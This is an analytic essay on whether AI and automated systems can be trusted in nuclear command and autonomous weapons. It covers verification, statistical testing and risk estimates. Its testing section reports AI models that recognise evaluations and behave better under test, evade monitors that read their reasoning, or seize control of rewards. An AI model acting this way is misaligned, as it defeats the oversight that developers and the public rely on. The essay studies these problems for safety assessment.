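The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one from Putin, but their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that an unprecedented AI threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. They conclude that the incentive to automate is real but limited, and they advise against automating.

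Their results give another reason for doubt. A threat works by making it more dangerous to cross a line than to respect it. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken strike by more than 13 points if NATO did not. On those figures, automation did not increase the safety advantage of holding back. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still help the side making the threat. That may be true if the other side can end the danger by giving in. But if the machine may fire anyway, the target has less to gain from giving in and perhaps more reason to try to disable the machine.

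The experiments also tested automation under the most favorable conditions, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy that it had given up control, and it could secretly take control back at any time. Still, Borning assumed that governments would want reliable control and might fail to get it. He did not consider that a government might see some benefit in appearing to lack it.

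### Reliability and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, raise some of the same questions on a smaller scale. Many opponents argue that a machine should never decide to kill a person, or that nobody could be held legally responsible when it killed the wrong one. Both arguments would apply even to a weapon that never malfunctioned. The argument that these weapons are unreliable is narrower, because it would no longer apply if engineers could show that a weapon was dependable enough.

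During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile homing in on radar and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. Both times, the crews had very little time to decide whether to fire, and the evidence the system gave them was wrong.

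American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that weapons be tested realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is sensible for a ship's defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could sink the ship, but it also means the directive sets no minimum for how much time or information the human must have.

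Anthropic made the reliability argument in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed it to allow every lawful military use of its Claude models. The company refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since a product can be unfit for a lawful use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

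Borning's reasoning applies only partly to autonomous weapons. No country can test its nuclear command system in a real nuclear crisis, whereas armies use drones every day and can learn from their failures. A single faulty drone also does far less damage than a mistaken nuclear launch. But thousands of drones running the same software may all make the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers it will try to trigger it. Speed is also a danger, as it was in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs cut the value of the American stock market by about a trillion dollars within minutes. The market recovered, but one could not expect the same of two armies whose weapons had begun reacting to each other.

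### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Most governments want rules. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a resolution in the General Assembly, which cannot bind its members. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried.

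The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Friday night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still spoke of negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three those words were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

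States agreed to spend two more years on a text, without settling its legal force. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty. Activists quoted in the same report say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

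Some observers and former officers now favour negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. The states most able to build the weapons could then decline to join. A treaty without them might still discourage others from buying or using such weapons, but it would not slow the competition among the leading military powers that Borning expected to create the pressure to remove people from decisions.

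## Why testing and proof cannot settle whether an AI system is safe

A government that takes people out of a decision needs some other reason to trust the result. Safety assurance is the engineering term for the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Borning found a gap in each of three kinds of assurance for nuclear command: proofs about programs, tests, and calculations of how likely an accident is. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce but test results harder to trust.

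### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification. By 1987 researchers had verified simple compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, but Borning judged that programs as complex as those analysing satellite data were well beyond what they could verify. His main objection would apply even if proofs were easy. People write the specification, and a proof shows only that the program agrees with it. Following Smith, he therefore preferred the term "proof of relative consistency" to "proof of correctness". The warning system that mistook the moon for missiles in 1960 would have made the same error even if engineers had proved that it met its specification.

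The Gemini V spacecraft landed 100 miles off target because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun. A proof would have shown that the program correctly implemented the programmer's model, even though the model was wrong.

A system can fail even when every part meets a correct specification. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019). The lander's legs normally gave off a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software treated this signal as a landing, as required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

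Specifying what the system should do is even harder with AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap Borning did, between what designers specify and what they intend. It also describes a problem he did not have, which is that training may produce a system that pursues a different goal even if the designers specify the right one. For example, a system rewarded for human approval might try to seize control of the rewards instead of doing what people want. Engineers can compare a conventional program's code with its specification, but they cannot check a trained model's goal this way because no line of code states it.

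### AI with provable guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to verify that an AI system is safe by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will not, assuming the world model is right.

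How hard it is to specify safe behavior depends on the task. Engineers already write specifications for robots that must not collide with things. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because its designers would have to define harm and then predict what people would do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means having none, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3.

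They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of error per step, ε, is one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. But somebody has to supply a value for ε, and events that nobody has thought of are the hardest to include in it.

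Their better reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A written list of what a radar in Greenland might detect would have given a reviewer some chance of noticing that the moon was missing. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI can correct its plan as it goes, while a proof has to cover every case in advance.

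The engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the biological guarantees people hope for would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but does not think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental as well as practical, because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but an engineer may only need to verify the easier cases.

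The main attempt to put the idea into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple, who first directed the programme, hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the job because, as he explained in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

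His successor, Nora Ammann, set out a new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical equipment. It still hopes to apply its work to power grids and clinical trials eventually, but for now it has moved towards software, where a formal description most closely matches the thing it describes.

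### How much survives cheap proof

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems, so Borning's view of what researchers could verify is out of date. Nobody needs to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check it. The proof covers every case, including those a tester would never try. If proofs become easy enough to produce, engineers could verify a program again after every repair, which would catch many of the new errors that Borning expected repairs to introduce.

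When proofs take little effort to produce, they can even help people write specifications. An AI could work out the surprising consequences of a draft specification and show them to its writers before anyone builds the system. But people still have to recognise which consequences are wrong.

The main difference between proving theorems and proving safety is that a theorem has a precise statement to prove. Mathematicians had agreed on what a famous conjecture said long before an AI proved it, but nobody has written an equally precise statement that a model will not cause serious harm. The same difficulty arises in much simpler systems. It would be easy to prove that a command post could detect any single changed digit in a message from NORAD, but in 1980 nobody had made that a requirement.

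Ammann reaches nearly the same conclusion as Borning, although she is far more hopeful about proof. She writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to examine these carefully. Borning was wrong about how far proof would advance, but his point about specifications matters more now because they will account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

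### How many tests are enough

Borning thought that people could be confident in a complex system only after a period of testing under conditions of actual use. He also noted that statistical testing takes "prohibitively long" to show that failures are rare.

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

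(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table treats each hour of operation as one trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system |
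|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

The last row is the rate at which two independent sensors would both give a false warning in the earlier example. No one could establish that rate by watching a single warning system.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that limit is only 63 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is three per million miles. They add that the result may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive towards the cars.

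AI developers can answer part of this objection by running thousands of copies of a model at once and completing millions of trials in a day, which nobody can do with a nuclear command system. But trials that only reword the same question are not independent. A model in wide use also receives far more requests than its testers can think of. If it passed 10,000 tests without a failure and then answered a billion requests a day, the 95% confidence bound on its failure rate would still allow about 300,000 failures a day.

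Testers can do better by looking for the inputs most likely to make a system fail, but an attacker may look harder. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before releasing it, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Rare conditions also cause failures without an attacker. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions an error in a search routine in the standard library of the Java programming language that affected only very large lists and went unnoticed for nine years.

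### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n rule assumes that a system behaves in tests as it will in use. The radar in Greenland had no idea whether anyone was testing it, but an AI model may notice that a situation is artificial and behave better because of it. In the worst case, a model never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, only the remaining n(1 − r) provide any evidence, and the bound becomes

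3 / (n(1 − r)).

A million tests without a failure would normally put an upper limit of three in a million on the failure rate. If the model recognised 99 per cent of them as tests, only the other 10,000 would count, and the limit would rise to three in 10,000. If it recognised all of them, the tests would provide no evidence about its behaviour outside testing.

There is evidence that models recognise tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's evaluations, reported more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card"). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings make its good results weaker evidence of safety, though they do not show that it was hiding dangerous behaviour.

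It is also hard to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, tracks cases in which a model writes about how it will be graded. That count would miss a model that recognised a test without writing about it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

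Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by using records of real work, and can monitor the model once it is in use. Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds a failure only after the model has acted. That may be acceptable for a coding mistake that someone can undo, but monitoring would be little help with a missile launch.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

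Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a developer can offer in place of proof. Part of it concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited misalignment. It based this partly on experience with earlier models and on experiments in which it tried to train misaligned ones. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise when they were being evaluated more often than it believed.

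Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

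Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

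The reason for their agreement matters as much as the agreement itself. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals, but the next model may be stronger. If an assessment would have given much the same result had the risk been higher, that result is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger of AI speeding up research and development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

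### Garwin's calculation

When testing cannot establish that a failure is rare enough, engineers often calculate the risk instead. Richard Garwin did this for his plan to launch about 50 missiles on satellite warning. The missiles would fire only if they received a secret 20-digit code, and he calculated the chance that lightning or electrical noise would produce it. He expected less than one stray signal a year. Even with 1,000 a minute, he wrote, the danger would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

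A thousand signals a minute is about 526 million a year. Each has a one in 10²⁰ chance of matching the code, so noise would launch the missiles about once in 190 billion years.

Borning called Garwin's calculation of the risk of accidental launch "correct in a narrow sense" but "most misleading", because it left out other things that could go wrong. Garwin's plan relied on one kind of sensor instead of two. He wanted to launch the missiles unarmed and arm them in flight, but the Soviet Union might see 50 missiles coming and retaliate at once. Garwin kept the missiles few and unarmed partly because of the risk of false warnings, but his figure for accidental launch did not include that risk.

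### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this kind of objection into a general formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

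The same assumed values would raise Garwin's figure nearly 200,000-fold, to about one in a million a year. A 40-digit code would not help, because it would reduce only the first term, which is already negligible.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they were all scrutinised as closely as the leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though they have every reason to be careful.

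Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The probability that all three are adequate is

P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculation are adequate. Suppose these are 99.9, 99 and 99.9 per cent. The argument as a whole is then sound with a probability of 98.8 per cent. A machine-checked proof could make the calculation practically certain, but the total would rise only to 98.9 per cent, because most of the doubt is about the model. The probability limits that Dalrymple and colleagues hope to prove have the same weakness, since they depend on the world model.

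Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is extremely low, almost any correction will raise it, even though a flawed argument can also overstate risk. They add that while no argument can be certain, a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. As with dual phenomenology, this works only if the two do not share a mistaken assumption.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which nobody can measure. A bad argument for safety does not make a system dangerous. Depending on the value they chose, someone could use the formula to condemn or approve almost any technology. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using rough probabilities anyway. When people cannot avoid a choice, doing nothing is one of the options, and they have to judge its risks with the same poor evidence.

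### Whether to keep AI out of nuclear command

Leveson, whose 1986 survey of software safety Borning cited in his 1988 chapter, thinks nuclear forces have avoided catastrophe largely because their engineers were very conservative. To prevent accidental detonations, for example, they relied on simple mechanical devices instead of software. She wants future NC3 systems to use only the most rigorous methods, which means that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited".

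Leveson is more optimistic than Borning about ordinary software. Borning used the space shuttle's delayed first launch as a warning, while Leveson admires the shuttle's software for its very low rate of errors in flight, which she credits to careful requirements and testing. She also developed a method for finding dangerous interactions between parts that each work correctly. In an example modelled on American missile defences, the orders to enable and to cancel firing travel by separate channels. If the enable order is delayed, it can arrive after the cancel order and leave the launcher ready to fire at a friendly target.

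Leveson objected in 2019 that nobody could show AI to be trustworthy enough. AI has become far more capable since, but the METR reviewers' doubts suggest that showing this is still a problem.

The opposing view is that an AI system should be compared with the people and machines it would replace, not with perfection. Borning himself accepted that nuclear forces could not do without computers. Officers also make mistakes, and old equipment fails. If AI would make fewer errors than the present arrangement, refusing to use it also carries a risk. A comparative standard is also easier to test. About 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to show that a program fails less often than a person who errs once in 1,000 cases, if the trials resembled real use.

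This argument works well for routine jobs such as spotting a faulty sensor, where NORAD has records of thousands of harmless signals and could compare a program with its own staff. It works much less well for deciding whether an attack is real during a crisis, because nobody knows the human error rate to compare the AI's with. Replacing several officers with copies of one model could also remove a safeguard, even if the model were better than any of them, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.
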